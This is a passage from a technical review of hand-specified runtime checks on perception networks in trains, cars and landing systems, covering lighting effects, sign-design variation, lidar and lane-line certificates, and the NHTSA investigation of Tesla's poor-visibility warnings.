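A refusal can be dangerous because the simulation ignored a refused report, just as it ignored an image with no detected signal, and kept the last accepted report in force. This is harmless if the refused report is "track free" and the train is already waiting, but refusing a "stop" report removes the only warning.

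When the check skipped stop signs, the share of safe runs returned to 80.4%, close to the 82.8% for the shield alone. With 500 runs in each setting, that 2.4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Almost all the extra danger must therefore have come from stop signs the check refused. Gruteser and colleagues attribute the remaining dangerous runs to the imperfect detector and to signals it missed.

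The check therefore also brought no measurable gain in safety once the shield was in place, even when the check could no longer refuse a stop sign. One possible reason is that the detector rarely made the mistake the check is best at catching. About 21,000 false detections still got through when the check skipped stop signs, roughly as many as with no check, so most were probably false reports of "stop". False stops delay a train but don't endanger it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much the check would help against a detector that often mistook "stop" for "track free".

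Dario and colleagues call the share of safe situations that a monitor wrongly rejects its "availability cost". The term suits a landing system, where a pilot can take over or go round again, but it would be misleading for this locomotive, where a wrong rejection could cause an accident. A better shield could cancel the train's permission to proceed whenever a report near a known signal failed the check, so that a wrong rejection would delay the train rather than endanger it. Gruteser and colleagues leave improvements to the shield for future work.

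With the shield in place, the controller received 9,155 correct detections without the check and 2,094 with it. This 77% drop can't be treated as the check's rejection rate because the totals come from different runs, and each accepted or refused report changes where the train goes, how long it stays near a signal and which images the program picks next. The trains with the check travelled only 12.5% less far, and the check may well have refused a larger share of these real images than of the pasted ones. Calculating a rejection rate would require the number of refusals, which Gruteser and colleagues don't report.

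The 63% figure is not an estimate of safety in a real yard. A quarter of all steps changed something in the surroundings, so signals probably returned to stop in front of the train far more often than they would in practice. Another simplification has the opposite effect. The program drew a new random image for each step, so a refusal in one step had little bearing on the next. On a real approach, a dirty or leaning sign looks much the same from one frame to the next, so a check that refuses it once is likely to refuse it again.

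### Which forms of transfer the tests touched

A test of transfer requires limits on the error rates to be set in advance, and the group set none for either rate. The second set of images comes closest to such a test, because the footage was new and the published tolerances were the same in 2023 and 2025. But Leuschel and colleagues also mention improvements to the algorithm during the project, and they don't say which images those improvements were based on.

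The tests included almost no new sign designs. The generated images contain altered copies of a few pictures, and only the mirrored Sh1 changes the design of the sign. None of the alterations tilts the sign or shows it from the side, so the 18-degree tolerance, the check's main allowance for viewpoint, was tested only on any lean already in the original pictures.

For light and weather, the test used blur, noise and two changes of brightness. A uniform change of brightness is a mild version of dusk or strong sunlight, and it leaves out shadows across the sign, glare, headlights, rain, fog and snow. Roßbach and Leuschel write that the alterations also simulate occlusion, but none of those they list covers part of a sign. They give one total for all the alterations, so a reader can't tell whether blur, darkness or small size caused most of the refusals.

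New scenes received the most attention. The backgrounds were real, and the footage changed between the two tests. But the check receives only the background that falls within the crop's margin around a pasted sign, and the lighting on the sign doesn't match the scene behind it. The simulation was a more realistic test because it used real signs in real surroundings, but all of its images came from a single track.

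Leuschel and colleagues say that the project's wider test method predicts how often errors will occur in service only if the test data are representative. Both versions of the sign study call for field tests.

No trial on a moving train seems to have followed. KI-LOK ended in September 2024, the month in which the partners showed their combined tools at InnoTrans, a railway trade fair in Berlin. The group's part of the demonstration showed the contours that the check had found in recorded images. The group also applied the idea to checking which way the track ahead curves, but the final report gives no error rates for that task. A bibliographic page, *Jan Roßbach*, lists two publications for 2025, the journal version of the sign study and an article on building software tools for the B modelling language. Neither reports a trial on a moving train.

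## Which visual features fail when light, weather or wear changes?

The images used to test the railway sign check included two brightness changes, each applied evenly across the sign. Outdoors, dusk dims the light from a sign, glare adds stray light, and dirt changes the sign's surface. A check that tolerates one of these changes can fail completely under another, and simple arithmetic can predict which changes will make it fail.

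### Dimmed light and added light

Leaving aside the camera's own corrections, the value of a pixel is roughly

p = a·r + b

where r is the share of light that the surface reflects, a depends on the illumination, the exposure and the air in between, and b is light that reached the pixel from somewhere else. Values run from 0 to 255, and the camera records anything brighter as 255. Dusk lowers a. Low sun or an oncoming headlamp scatters light inside the lens, which raises b over much of the image. Fog does both, because its droplets block some of the light from the sign and scatter daylight towards the camera.

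Suppose a sign's white paint reflects 80% of the light and its black paint 4%, and a camera with a fixed exposure records them at noon as 200 and 10. Here are three simple tests that a check might use:

- Brightness: white must be above 90 and black below it.
- Edge: the step from black to white must be at least 50.
- Ratio: white must be at least three times as bright as black.

The values below are calculated from the formula, not measured.

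| Condition | White | Black | Brightness | Edge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 200 | 10 | holds | holds | holds |
| Half the light | 100 | 5 | holds | holds | holds |
| Dusk, a quarter of the light | 50 | 2.5 | fails | fails | holds |
| Low sun, 100 added everywhere | 255 | 110 | fails | holds | fails |
| Fog, sign at 40 m | 186 | 129 | fails | holds | fails |

At dusk the whole sign falls below the brightness threshold of 90 and turns into one black patch. A program that looks for two white half-discs finds neither, so it rejects a correct report. In low sun both paints end up above 90, so the stripe disappears and the program finds one white disc instead of two halves.

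The brightness check still works at half the noon light, and it would also work at one and a half times the noon light, where the values are 255 and 15. Roßbach and Leuschel used these two brightness levels, if their levels are multipliers. A check with this threshold could therefore pass both of their brightness tests and still fail every evening. It would fail on every sign along the line at once, so a second sign would not help.

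The edge test still works when light is added because the same amount falls on both sides of the edge. Dimming doesn't break the ratio test because it shrinks both values by the same factor. At dusk, however, the ratio test depends on a black value of 2.5, which sensor noise could easily double or reduce to zero.

Real cameras adjust their exposure, which keeps the threshold working on many evenings. But they usually set exposure from the whole image, so a small sign against a bright evening sky stays dark. Choosing the threshold from the crop itself has the same weakness. If the sky behind the sign measures 240 and the sign's light and dark parts measure 50 and 2.5, a threshold halfway between the brightest and darkest values is about 121. Both parts of the sign fall below it, and the sign again becomes one black patch. A longer exposure also smears a moving image, which rounds off corners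 and can close a thin stripe. Adjusting exposure cannot remove glare either, because it scales the stray light along with the light from the sign.

In fog, the result depends on distance. The share of the sign's light that reaches the camera is about

t = e^(−3d/V)

where d is the distance and V the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. At 40 metres in fog with 100 metres' visibility, t is 0.3. If the fog itself has a brightness of 180, white becomes 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 180 = 186, and black becomes 129. The black stripe does not drop below 90 until the camera is about 21 metres away. A locomotive moving at 25 km/h and slowing by 0.5 metres per second squared needs 48 metres to stop, so a check with this threshold would accept the stop sign too late.

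A template match compares the image with a stored pattern. If the program first subtracts the average brightness and divides by the spread, the result is the same for any a and b, so the match holds in every row of the table, apart from the effects of noise. This makes it the best of these tests for even changes of light, but it is weak when the light is uneven. If a shadow covers half of a sign and cuts the light there to a fifth, the white paint measures 40 in the shade and 200 in the sun, and the pattern no longer looks like the template. Dividing by the spread also magnifies faint patterns, so a stain on a foggy wall can count as much as a painted sign. That could cause false acceptances, whereas most of the failures above are false rejections.

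### Colour

Colour rules often compare channels to cancel out brightness. For example, a rule might call a pixel red if its red value is at least 1.5 times its green value. Red paint measuring 180 in red and 40 in green passes, and it still passes at a quarter of the light, when the values are 45 and 10. In the fog described above, the added grey light raises the green value to 138 while red stays at 180, so the ratio drops to 1.3 and the paint fails the rule.

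Low sun causes the reverse error because its light contains less green and blue than midday light. If a grey wall with red and green values of 120 each loses a third of its green, the values become 120 and 80, and the wall counts as red unless the camera corrects the colour balance. Old sodium street lamps give off almost nothing but yellow light, so there is little colour to compare.

The German railway sign check ignores colour, so it escapes these problems.

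### Rain, dirt, snow and fading

Raindrops on the lens or windscreen bend the light and blur patches of the image. A blurred patch over a sign's edge can leave a gap in the outline, which the program needs to be closed. On a wet road at night, water reflects headlamps as long bright streaks that resemble painted lines, while the real lines look fainter because the paint under the water returns less light to the camera.

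Where dirt lands matters more than how much there is. The railway check measures the area inside each outline, so a splash of mud in the middle of a white half-disc may leave the outer outline and the measured area unchanged. The same splash at the edge reduces the measured area. If one half-disc loses more than a fifth of its area and the other stays clean, the pair fails the condition that the areas be similar. A dark streak across a half-disc splits it in two. Snow stuck to the black stripe can join the two halves into a single white shape, so the check has no pair to compare.

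Fading changes a surface's reflectance, so better exposure won't undo it. As white paint wears off a grey road, the difference and the ratio between their brightnesses both shrink, even at noon. Red pigments tend to fade in sunlight towards pink or orange, so an old sign slowly drifts out of any fixed colour range. Fading is gradual and an inspector can measure it, so a check's designers could state how much wear they allow, and the operator could repaint before wear exceeds that limit.

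### What the builders of sign readers learned

Engineers had these problems long before anyone proposed certificates for neural networks. Many traffic sign readers of the 1990s and 2000s first searched for patches of sign colour and then tested their shape. Thresholds on raw red, green and blue values failed when the light changed, so designers switched to hue and ratios between channels, which can handle dimming but not fog or glare. Other sign readers started from shape, counting each edge pixel as a vote for the circles or triangles it might belong to. This method worked better when colour was poor, but it needed clean edges and produced false candidates in cluttered scenes.

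The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark of 2013 compared methods on 900 road photographs. A hand-built baseline that voted for known shapes performed far worse than the best learned detectors, which were close to perfect on round prohibition signs. The photographs varied in sign size, viewpoint and clutter as well as lighting, so lighting alone does not explain the gap.

Several of the strongest entries used a hand-designed feature, so the results do not show that such features had failed. This feature counts edge directions in each small region and scales the counts by the local contrast. The scaling cancels uniform changes in a and b, much as the normalised template does. The entrants fitted the boundary between sign and background to examples instead of setting it by hand. A runtime check with hand-set tolerances reintroduces a hand-set boundary. Its task is easier because the detector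 has already found the sign, but its thresholds must work under the same lighting conditions.

### A camera certificate for lane lines

Jackson and colleagues ran their lane-line monitor on recordings from a real car. Its certificate contains the camera image, the left and right lane lines as quadratic curves in a top-down view, the matrix that converts between that view and the camera's, and the brightness thresholds for processing the image.

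The first test is geometric. The monitor measures the distance straight across from points along the left curve to the right curve. This distance must stay nearly constant, and its average must be close to the legal lane width. The test uses only the proposed curves, so light does not affect it directly and it works as well at night as at noon. For the same reason, it cannot detect whether there is any paint on the road.

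The second test looks for the paint, in four steps:

1. The monitor marks every pixel that is either on an edge or brighter than a threshold.
2. It converts the proposed curves to the camera's view.
3. It builds a filter in the shape of each curve, slightly blurred to allow small errors, and gives more weight to the part nearest the car. Pixels beside the curve count against the match.
4. It slides each filter over its half of the marked image. The best match must lie on the proposed line and exceed a fixed score.

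The penalty in the third step protects against glare. If low sun pushes a whole patch of road over the brightness threshold, the marked pixels beside the line cancel out those on it, and the score stays low. Accepting either an edge or a bright pixel also helps in fog, where edges can survive after brightness is no longer useful. It helps less in the dark because, as the table above shows, fixed brightness and edge thresholds both fail at dusk. A car's headlamps partly offset this.

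Jackson and colleagues intended the main system to choose the thresholds for each image, which would let the monitor adapt to the light without becoming more complicated. They replayed data from openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, but could not find suitable thresholds in the recordings. They used constants instead, so the design they tested was less adaptable than the one they proposed. If the main system did choose the thresholds, a faulty one could pick values that happen to favour its own wrong lines. The penalty for neighbouring pixels limits this risk but does not remove it.

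The recordings came from comma2k19, a public driving data set, and included ordinary streets and a rainy night. The monitor several times caught lane lines that openpilot had placed wrongly. Some of these errors were hard to see in the camera image and became clear only in a view from above, which suggests that the geometric test was largely responsible for catching them. Openpilot corrected itself within a few seconds each time. In a separate trial on the model car, the experimenters laid extra strips of coloured tape to mislead a simple lane finder, and the monitor rejected all the bad lines it produced.

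The monitor rejected real lanes when a line had faded or queuing cars hid the lines. Lowering the fixed score threshold would make it accept more worn lines, but also more cracks, tar seams and wet streaks. No threshold can help with hidden lines, because the image contains no evidence of them. Jackson and colleagues suggest gathering evidence over successive frames, so that the monitor could still accept a lane seen a moment ago while a car blocks the view.

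They also argue that the monitor only exposes the problem of poor paint, and that self-driving cars might just need better road markings. This is partly fair, since a barely visible line is weak evidence for a lane, and relying on it is risky with or without a monitor. But their argument amounts to restricting the system to well-painted roads, and a car would need to detect where those roads end before its monitor started to reject good lanes.

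Jackson and colleagues reported no error rates. They write that the monitor was right in most cases, but they don't say how many frames they replayed or how many correct lanes it rejected, and they give no separate result for the rainy night. The experiment shows that such a check can catch real errors, but not whether it transfers from day to night.

The camera monitor was also about ten times as long as the lidar monitor, at 325 lines of code including library calls. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels more than five metres. The paper describes this as too slow for a real product, but close to the speed one would need.

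### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

A system can test whether the camera's view is good enough to trust, instead of testing each reported object. Tesla's cars have such a system, and a US investigation into it provides some rare evidence from public roads.

In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. The agency had identified four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

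In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. At that time it introduced what the US regulator, NHTSA, calls a degradation detection system, which was meant to recognise when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver in time to respond. NHTSA had counted nine crashes by the end of its preliminary investigation. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them the car had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

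A sign check could not have prevented those last failures, because a missed vehicle produces no report to check. A monitor that checks the view could have, but it uses images from the same cameras, so it has to recognise fog from an image that fog has already degraded. A pale, featureless patch in that image might be fog, a white lorry or an empty sky.

Tesla began to develop an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. These numbers do not give a failure rate, because investigators picked only cases where a crash had happened, and nobody has published how often the system warned drivers correctly. NHTSA adds that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting.

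Tesla has also said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Working from raw sensor values could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover an object from pixels saturated by the sun. Tesla has not published enough detail to judge the claim.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the opening document, NHTSA extends its concern to the updated system and lists six more incidents to examine. In July it sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns a 2024 change that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and needless braking, and whether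 those changes made the system miss more real cases.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to submit eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The rest were due on 12 August. The investigation appears to still be open as of early December 2026, with no recall announced.

It is not public whether the degradation detection system is hand-specified or learned. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its explanation of how the system behaves in reduced visibility permanently confidential. NHTSA asked for the size of the training sets and the classification cut-offs behind two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", which suggests that the system is learned but does not confirm that such training sets exist.

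A Tesla patent supports the same conclusion. *Fail-safe corrective actions based on vision information for autonomous vehicles* (Balakrishnan, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained network that divides each camera image into rectangles and scores the loss of visibility in each one, so that the car can slow down. The patent does not show whether Tesla has installed this network. Other companies do use learned monitors for this job. On the developer blog of the chip maker Nvidia, Bajpayee describes a neural network trained to assess how clear a camera's view is and, if it is poor, why.

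If Tesla's system is learned, the nine crashes would show that training a monitor on examples is not enough by itself to handle glare and fog, and they would not be evidence against hand-written rules.

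## Do the specified features hold for other sign designs and misleading scenes?

A check can also fail in perfect light if the sign's design differs from the one it specifies. A stop sign is a red octagon in Germany but a red triangle pointing down in Japan. The United States had other types of stop sign until 1966, and some private land in Hawaii still has blue or green ones, according to AARoads Wiki's *Stop sign*. A check that looks for a red octagon would always reject correct reports of the Japanese and Hawaiian signs.

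### Features fixed by law and features of habit

Many countries base their road signs on a treaty signed in Vienna in 1968. Riigi Teataja, Estonia's official gazette, publishes the version that applied until November 2026 as *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968). That version describes two stop signs, and each country had to choose one. One is the red octagon, and the other is a circle with a red border and a white or yellow background, containing a give-way triangle and the word "STOP". The table compares the wording for the octagon with the wording for speed limits.

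| Feature | Octagonal stop sign | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Octagon | Circle |
| Ground | Red | White or yellow |
| Border | Not mentioned | Wide and red |
| Inscription | "STOP" in white, in English or the national language, at least a third of the sign's height | A figure in black or dark blue, in the country's usual unit |
| Normal size | About 0.9 m high | At least 0.6 m across outside towns |

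This wording doesn't mention the white rim around the octagon, although AARoads Wiki's *Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals* lists it as if it were part of the rule. UN experts who compared the signs of 36 countries reported in UNECE's *Final report* (2021) that even the treaty's own pictures were inconsistent about outer rims. A check that looks for a white ring around a red shape therefore relies on common practice. Its author would have trouble noticing this from German photographs, because every stop sign in them has the rim.

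The lettering is not much more reliable. *TSCLIP* (2024), a paper on recognising signs from ten regions, gives examples of stop signs in local languages from China, Iran, India, Turkey and Russia. A check for the letters S-T-O-P would reject the ones without the English word. A check only for white marks at least a third as high as the sign might accept them all, because the treaty requires that height in any language.

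The red bar across a prohibition sign looks essential but is optional. Each country can choose whether its "no cycling" sign, a bicycle in a red ring, includes the bar. Electronic signs may swap light and dark, so a speed limit can appear as bright digits on a black background, but the ring must stay red. A check that requires dark digits on a light background would reject the electronic version, while one that tests only the ring would accept it. Temporary signs at roadworks may have a yellow background in a country whose permanent signs have a white one.

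It is safer to base a check on a feature fixed by law, because road authorities have to follow the law and announce changes. The German signal rules fix the slope of the stripe, which is the most important feature in the railway sign check. But the same rules also let the railway show Sh1 as two white lights, with the right one higher. The check fits a line to each shape separately, and a round light has no clear direction, so the check would probably reject the signal.

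The law binds the authority that puts up the sign, but someone can still alter the sign later. In 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee put a strip of black tape on an American 35 mph sign to lengthen the middle bar of the 3. The camera system in two 2016 Teslas read the sign as 85. A check on the sign's outline and colours would have accepted that reading, because the tape left both unchanged.

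### When the law changes the design

According to the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026), a new version of the treaty took effect on 12 November 2026 for every member country except Chile and the Netherlands, which rejected it. The new text, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake verkeerstekens*, 2026), gives countries 15 years to replace signs that no longer conform, and old and new signs may stand side by side until then.

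*Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's community forum, reports that the new version of the convention drops the circular stop sign, among other designs, and names Cuba and Pakistan as the countries affected. If they follow the timetable, their roads could have both circular and octagonal stop signs until 2041. A check written for only one of these shapes would reject every stop sign of the other shape. Developers of such checks had some warning, because the UN circulated the proposal in May 2025, 18 months before it took effect.

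Even this harmonisation leaves differences. Chile refused partly because it objects to making the two arrows on a priority sign equally wide, as it considers a thicker arrow a clearer signal to give way (*Chile*, 2025). The old wording for the sign that tells drivers to give way to oncoming traffic on a narrow stretch of road specifies one black arrow and one red arrow, but doesn't mention their width. If Chile means this sign, a check that compares the arrows' widths would work in Chile and fail in countries that adopt the new drawing.

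### What happens to recognition across borders

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, measured the effect of a redesign while holding almost everything else constant. They took 14 photographed signs from Austrian motorways and digitally replaced the pictograms with 24 others, in three designs: current Austrian, proposed new Austrian and German. They then added blur, noise or rain and reduced the resolution. Each picture had the same background and degradation in all three designs, including the same individual streaks of rain.

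Networks classified about 99% of images correctly on the sign design they were trained on, and between 75% and 84% on other designs. A few signs caused most of the drop. Networks trained on German pictograms recognised only 1.1% of the current Austrian signs that ban lorries with trailers, and often mistook them for the ban on all lorries. The German pictogram shows the whole lorry in front of the trailer, while the Austrian one shows only a small part of it. Maletzky and colleagues couldn't explain why networks transferred best between the German and current Austrian designs, even though a person would probably find the German and new Austrian ones more alike.

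The loss is smaller when training covers many countries. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, assembled more than a million sign images in 454 categories. They held out one data set at a time, along with all other images from its region if it came from a single region, then trained networks on the rest and tested them on the held-out images. ResNet50, a standard image network, averaged 89.0% over ten of these tests, compared with 92.6% on the ordinary test set. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, scored 93.5% and 95.3%. The test sets differ, so the gaps are only a rough measure of how much performance drops across borders. Some individual results also differed much more than the averages. On Polish signs, ResNet50 scored 84.6% and CLIP 97.2%.

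All these figures are for networks that classify signs. There appears to be no published false rejection or false acceptance rate for a hand-specified sign check tested on another country's designs, and the networks' accuracy losses are a poor guide to those rates. A network usually gets some foreign signs right and others wrong. A check for a red octagon would accept most Iranian stop signs, since only the writing differs, and reject practically all Japanese ones, so an average over both countries would not describe its performance in either.

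The lorry signs also show that legally fixed features may not be enough to identify a sign. Both bans are round with a red border in all three designs, so a check on shape and border would transfer well. But it would accept a ban on lorries with trailers that the network had labelled as a ban on all lorries. To tell them apart, the check would have to describe the lorry, which is the part that designers redraw. The treaty encourages this by giving each family of signs a common shape and colour while letting countries modify the symbols within limits. The features most likely to stay the same across countries therefore often identify only the family. The octagon and the German railway stripe are exceptions, because each is a fixed feature that also distinguishes its sign from similar ones.

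### Real signs that do not apply

A detection can have the right class and a well-placed box and still mislead the vehicle. A shunting yard has many parallel tracks, and a camera often has several signals in view. Roßbach and Leuschel write that they "ignore the selection of relevant signals" and deal only with detection. If the detector correctly reports a "track free" sign on the neighbouring track, the check should accept it under its own specification, and the train could then pass a stop sign on its own track.

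Neither of the check's error rates reflects this danger, because accepting the report counts as correct. A check could therefore transfer perfectly to a new yard while the train obeyed the wrong signals.

Much of the information about who must obey a road sign is outside the sign itself. Under the old Riigi Teataja text, a sign above the road may apply to a single lane, and a small panel under a speed limit sign may restrict the limit to heavy vehicles. If the detector draws its box around the disc alone, the crop leaves out the panel, and a car might slow to 60 on a motorway because of a limit for lorries. Such unnecessary braking is usually a nuisance, but accepting a higher limit meant for the next lane can be dangerous.

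Signs also appear on moving vehicles. Some European countries require heavy vehicles to show their own speed limit on a disc at the back, and road crews carry ordinary signs on open lorries. In 2021 a driver filmed a Tesla's display while following a lorry loaded with unlit traffic lights, and the display showed one traffic light after another coming towards the car.

### Pictures and lookalikes

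Detecting a picture of a sign as a real sign is a false detection, but a good picture has every feature in the specification because it copies a real sign. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made a Tesla stop by showing a stop sign for less than a second within an advertisement on a digital billboard. No public evidence suggests that the car was running a hand-specified check, but a check for a red octagon would have accepted the image.

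Better thresholds wouldn't help a check that uses only the crop tell a real sign from a poster of one. Such a check is a function f(x, k), where x is the cropped image and k is the claimed class. If the sign and the poster produce the same x, the function returns the same answer for both, whatever its tolerances. In practice the two crops will differ a little, for example in the grain of the print or the glow of a screen, but no one has put these features in a specification.

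The railway check crops the image to the box, which discards surrounding information that might help. Using that information would require both a larger crop and a separate test for the surroundings.

The treaty bans boards that people might confuse with road signs. This removes some lookalikes, but not the ones that matter most for a check with few features. For example, two pale planks on a shed could pass the railway check as a stop sign, but the ban would not cover them because they would not fool a driver.

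### One specification per country

A system could handle foreign sign designs with a separate specification for each country, selected by the vehicle's location. Each specification would still be short and readable, but someone would have to write it, test it and revise it when the design changes. While a country is replacing an old design with a new one, it would need a specification for each. The trusted base would also grow to include the component that determines which country the vehicle is in.

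A maker could avoid selecting a country by accepting any report that fits at least one specification. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes this kind of rule as a Boolean OR, in contrast to an AND, which requires every source to agree. The survey lists "red", "circle" and "octagon" as possible attributes of a German stop sign. Joining the two shapes with OR would cover both stop signs in the old treaty, but joining them with AND would rule out every sign, because no outline can be both a circle and an octagon.

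When specifications are combined with OR, their false acceptances accumulate. If ten specifications each accept a different 1% of false detections, the combination accepts 10%. Sign meanings can also conflict between countries. UNECE notes that the old treaty allowed mandatory signs to be white with a red rim, a style found across Latin America, so a black bicycle in a red ring can mean "bicycles only" in one country and "no bicycles" in another. A check that combined both countries' specifications would accept either label for the same sign.

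### Looser tolerances

Makers might instead widen the tolerances until one specification covers several designs, but a wide tolerance for shape soon accepts other signs too. One simple measure of shape is the share of its smallest enclosing circle that a sign fills. A circle fills 100%, a regular octagon 90%, a square 64% and an equilateral triangle 41%. A check that accepts anything from 90% to 100% covers both of the treaty's stop signs, but also every round speed limit sign. Extending the range down to 41% to include the Japanese triangle would let in square signs as well. Two narrow ranges, around 41% and 90%, would be much safer than a single wide range.

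Looser tolerances make more sense for small variations of a single design, such as leaning posts. The table below uses invented figures to illustrate the trade-off in setting the railway check's tilt limit. In this example, the lean of genuine stop signs is normally distributed around level, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees in the yard where the author tuned the check and 10 degrees in an older yard. The example also includes parallel pairs of background shapes, which point in all directions equally often and meet all the other conditions.

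| Tilt limit | Real signs rejected, first yard | Real signs rejected, older yard | Background pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8° | 18% | 42% | 9% |
| 12° | 5% | 23% | 13% |
| 18° | 0.3% | 7% | 20% |
| 22° | under 0.1% | 3% | 24% |

In the first yard, raising the limit above 18 degrees gains almost nothing. In the older yard, it more than halves the false rejections but accepts a fifth more background pairs. Someone who set the limit after seeing only the first yard would have no reason to go above 18 degrees. An 8-degree limit would have stopped the false "stop" that Roßbach and Leuschel show, but by these figures it would reject two in five real stop signs in the older yard.

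The limit can't go much higher, because the ranges for "stop" and "track free" meet at 22.5 degrees. Beyond that, a single pair of shapes could pass as either.

Background shapes in a real yard don't point in all directions equally often, because fences, walls, posts and window frames are mostly level or upright. The last column is therefore probably too low for the horizontal stripe of Sh0 and the vertical one of Wn7, and too high for the diagonal of Sh1. Mistaking an upright pair for Wn7 is the more serious error, because Wn7 lets the train proceed. Roßbach and Leuschel published results for only one set of tolerances, so the real trade-off for their check is unknown.

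### Adding context

To reject a perfect sign in the wrong place, the system needs information from outside the crop, such as a map, a distance measurement or the sign's movement between frames. Separate specifications and looser tolerances don't help. Gruteser and colleagues added a safety shield to their simulated locomotive that ignored signals where its map had none. Such a shield would reject a sign on a passing lorry. It would also reject a sign on the next track if the map recorded which track each signal belonged to and the system could locate the sign precisely enough. But a temporary stop sign that workers had put up that morning would be missing from the map too, and if the shield ignored it, the train might not stop.

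## Do checks on geometry, motion and maps transfer better than checks on appearance?

A check on physical facts should transfer better than a check on appearance, because a runway's length and a parked lorry's solidity stay the same in fog or at night, while colours and outlines can change a lot. The weakness of this hypothesis is that checks can test physical facts only through measurements from a sensor or a network, which bad weather can also spoil.

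### What the lidar certificate guarantees

Jackson and colleagues' lidar monitor is the clearest test case because its evidence consists of distances. The monitor accepts a certificate, which arranges lidar points in horizontal rows, only if the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance and cover the lane without wide gaps. To measure the gaps, it projects the points onto an upright plane at the stopping distance. Neighbouring points in a row may be at most g apart, neighbouring rows may be at most v apart, and no point may be more than e above or below the height of its row. An accepted certificate therefore rules out any obstacle that is both wider than g and taller than v + e. Lidar supplies its own light, so the guarantee works equally well at night.

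The hardware limits how small v can be. The sensor on the model car has 16 beams spaced 2 degrees apart, which puts neighbouring rows 35 centimetres apart at 10 metres and about 1.05 metres apart at 30 metres, where a fallen tree trunk could lie between two rows. Jackson and colleagues note that the main system cannot tighten this spacing, so thin horizontal obstacles are harder to rule out than thin upright ones.

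Most measurement failures lead to false rejections. If heavy snow leaves too few good points, the gaps become too wide and the car stops. A rising road can also cause a false rejection. Suppose the sensor sits 1.8 metres above the road and its lowest useful beam should pass 20 centimetres above the surface at 30 metres. If the road ahead climbs at 1%, the beam hits the surface at about 28 metres, and the monitor treats the road as an obstacle.

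Glass and mirrors are more dangerous. A beam can pass through a glass panel and return from a wall behind it, which gives the monitor false evidence of a clear path. The tests with confetti and plastic cables did not cover this case. Scraps of paper indoors also don't weaken a lidar beam as fog does, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran.

### Lane lines that must lie on the road

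A camera check cannot easily distinguish a line on the road from a line on a wall beside it. Jackson and colleagues added lidar to their lane-line certificate because of a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier. The main system selects lidar points along each proposed line and fits a plane to the road surface. The monitor then checks that the points match the lines and lie close to the plane.

To test this, the experimenters stuck one strip of tape to the floor and another to a raised platform. In the car's camera image, the two strips looked like an ordinary lane. The monitor rejected the certificate because the points on the right-hand strip were too high.

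The check no longer depends on how the line looks, but it now needs a nearly flat road. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their plane fitting works poorly on steep slopes and uneven surfaces. If a road starts to climb at a 3% grade, its surface 30 metres ahead is 90 centimetres above a plane fitted to the road near the car. A tolerance wide enough to accept real lines there would also accept a line along the top of a typical concrete barrier, which is about 80 centimetres high.

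The main system also supplies the plane without proof that it is correct, so the plane-fitting code becomes part of the trusted base. Jackson and colleagues hope to remove it from that base by including low-lying points in the certificate as evidence of where the ground is.

### Runway corners that must fit one position

Airports publish the exact dimensions of their runways, which gives a landing system a much stronger constraint. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, turned it into a check with four steps:

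1. A network reports where the runway's four corners are in the image, with a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners.
3. The program calculates where the real corners would appear from that position.
4. It divides each difference between a reported and a calculated coordinate by the standard deviation, adds up the squares, and rejects the report if the sum is too large.

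The method comes from satellite navigation, where receivers use surplus satellites to find a faulty one. Four corners provide eight numbers, and position and orientation use up six, so two are left to reveal a contradiction. If the errors are normally distributed and the standard deviations are right, the sum S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom:

P(S > s) = e^(−s/2)

A threshold of 9.2 would therefore reject 1% of good reports.

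Valentin and colleagues tested the check on 1,261 images from LARD, the public runway data set that Dario and colleagues also used. They simulated a fault by moving the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true place in every image. The faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones in a plot, but the paper gives no detection rate and no separate results for different lighting.

They split the images into training and validation sets at random, so the same runway could appear in both, and the result provides little evidence about new airports. Dario and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all images of a runway in the same set, because those images are too similar to split.

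This check's geometry is hand-specified, but its tolerance comes from the network's own standard deviations, which were about 20% too small on the validation images. By the formula above, an error of that size raises the false rejection rate from 1% to 4%. If fog made the real errors twice as large as predicted, the rate would be 32%. Valentin and colleagues warn that the network can also be confident and badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

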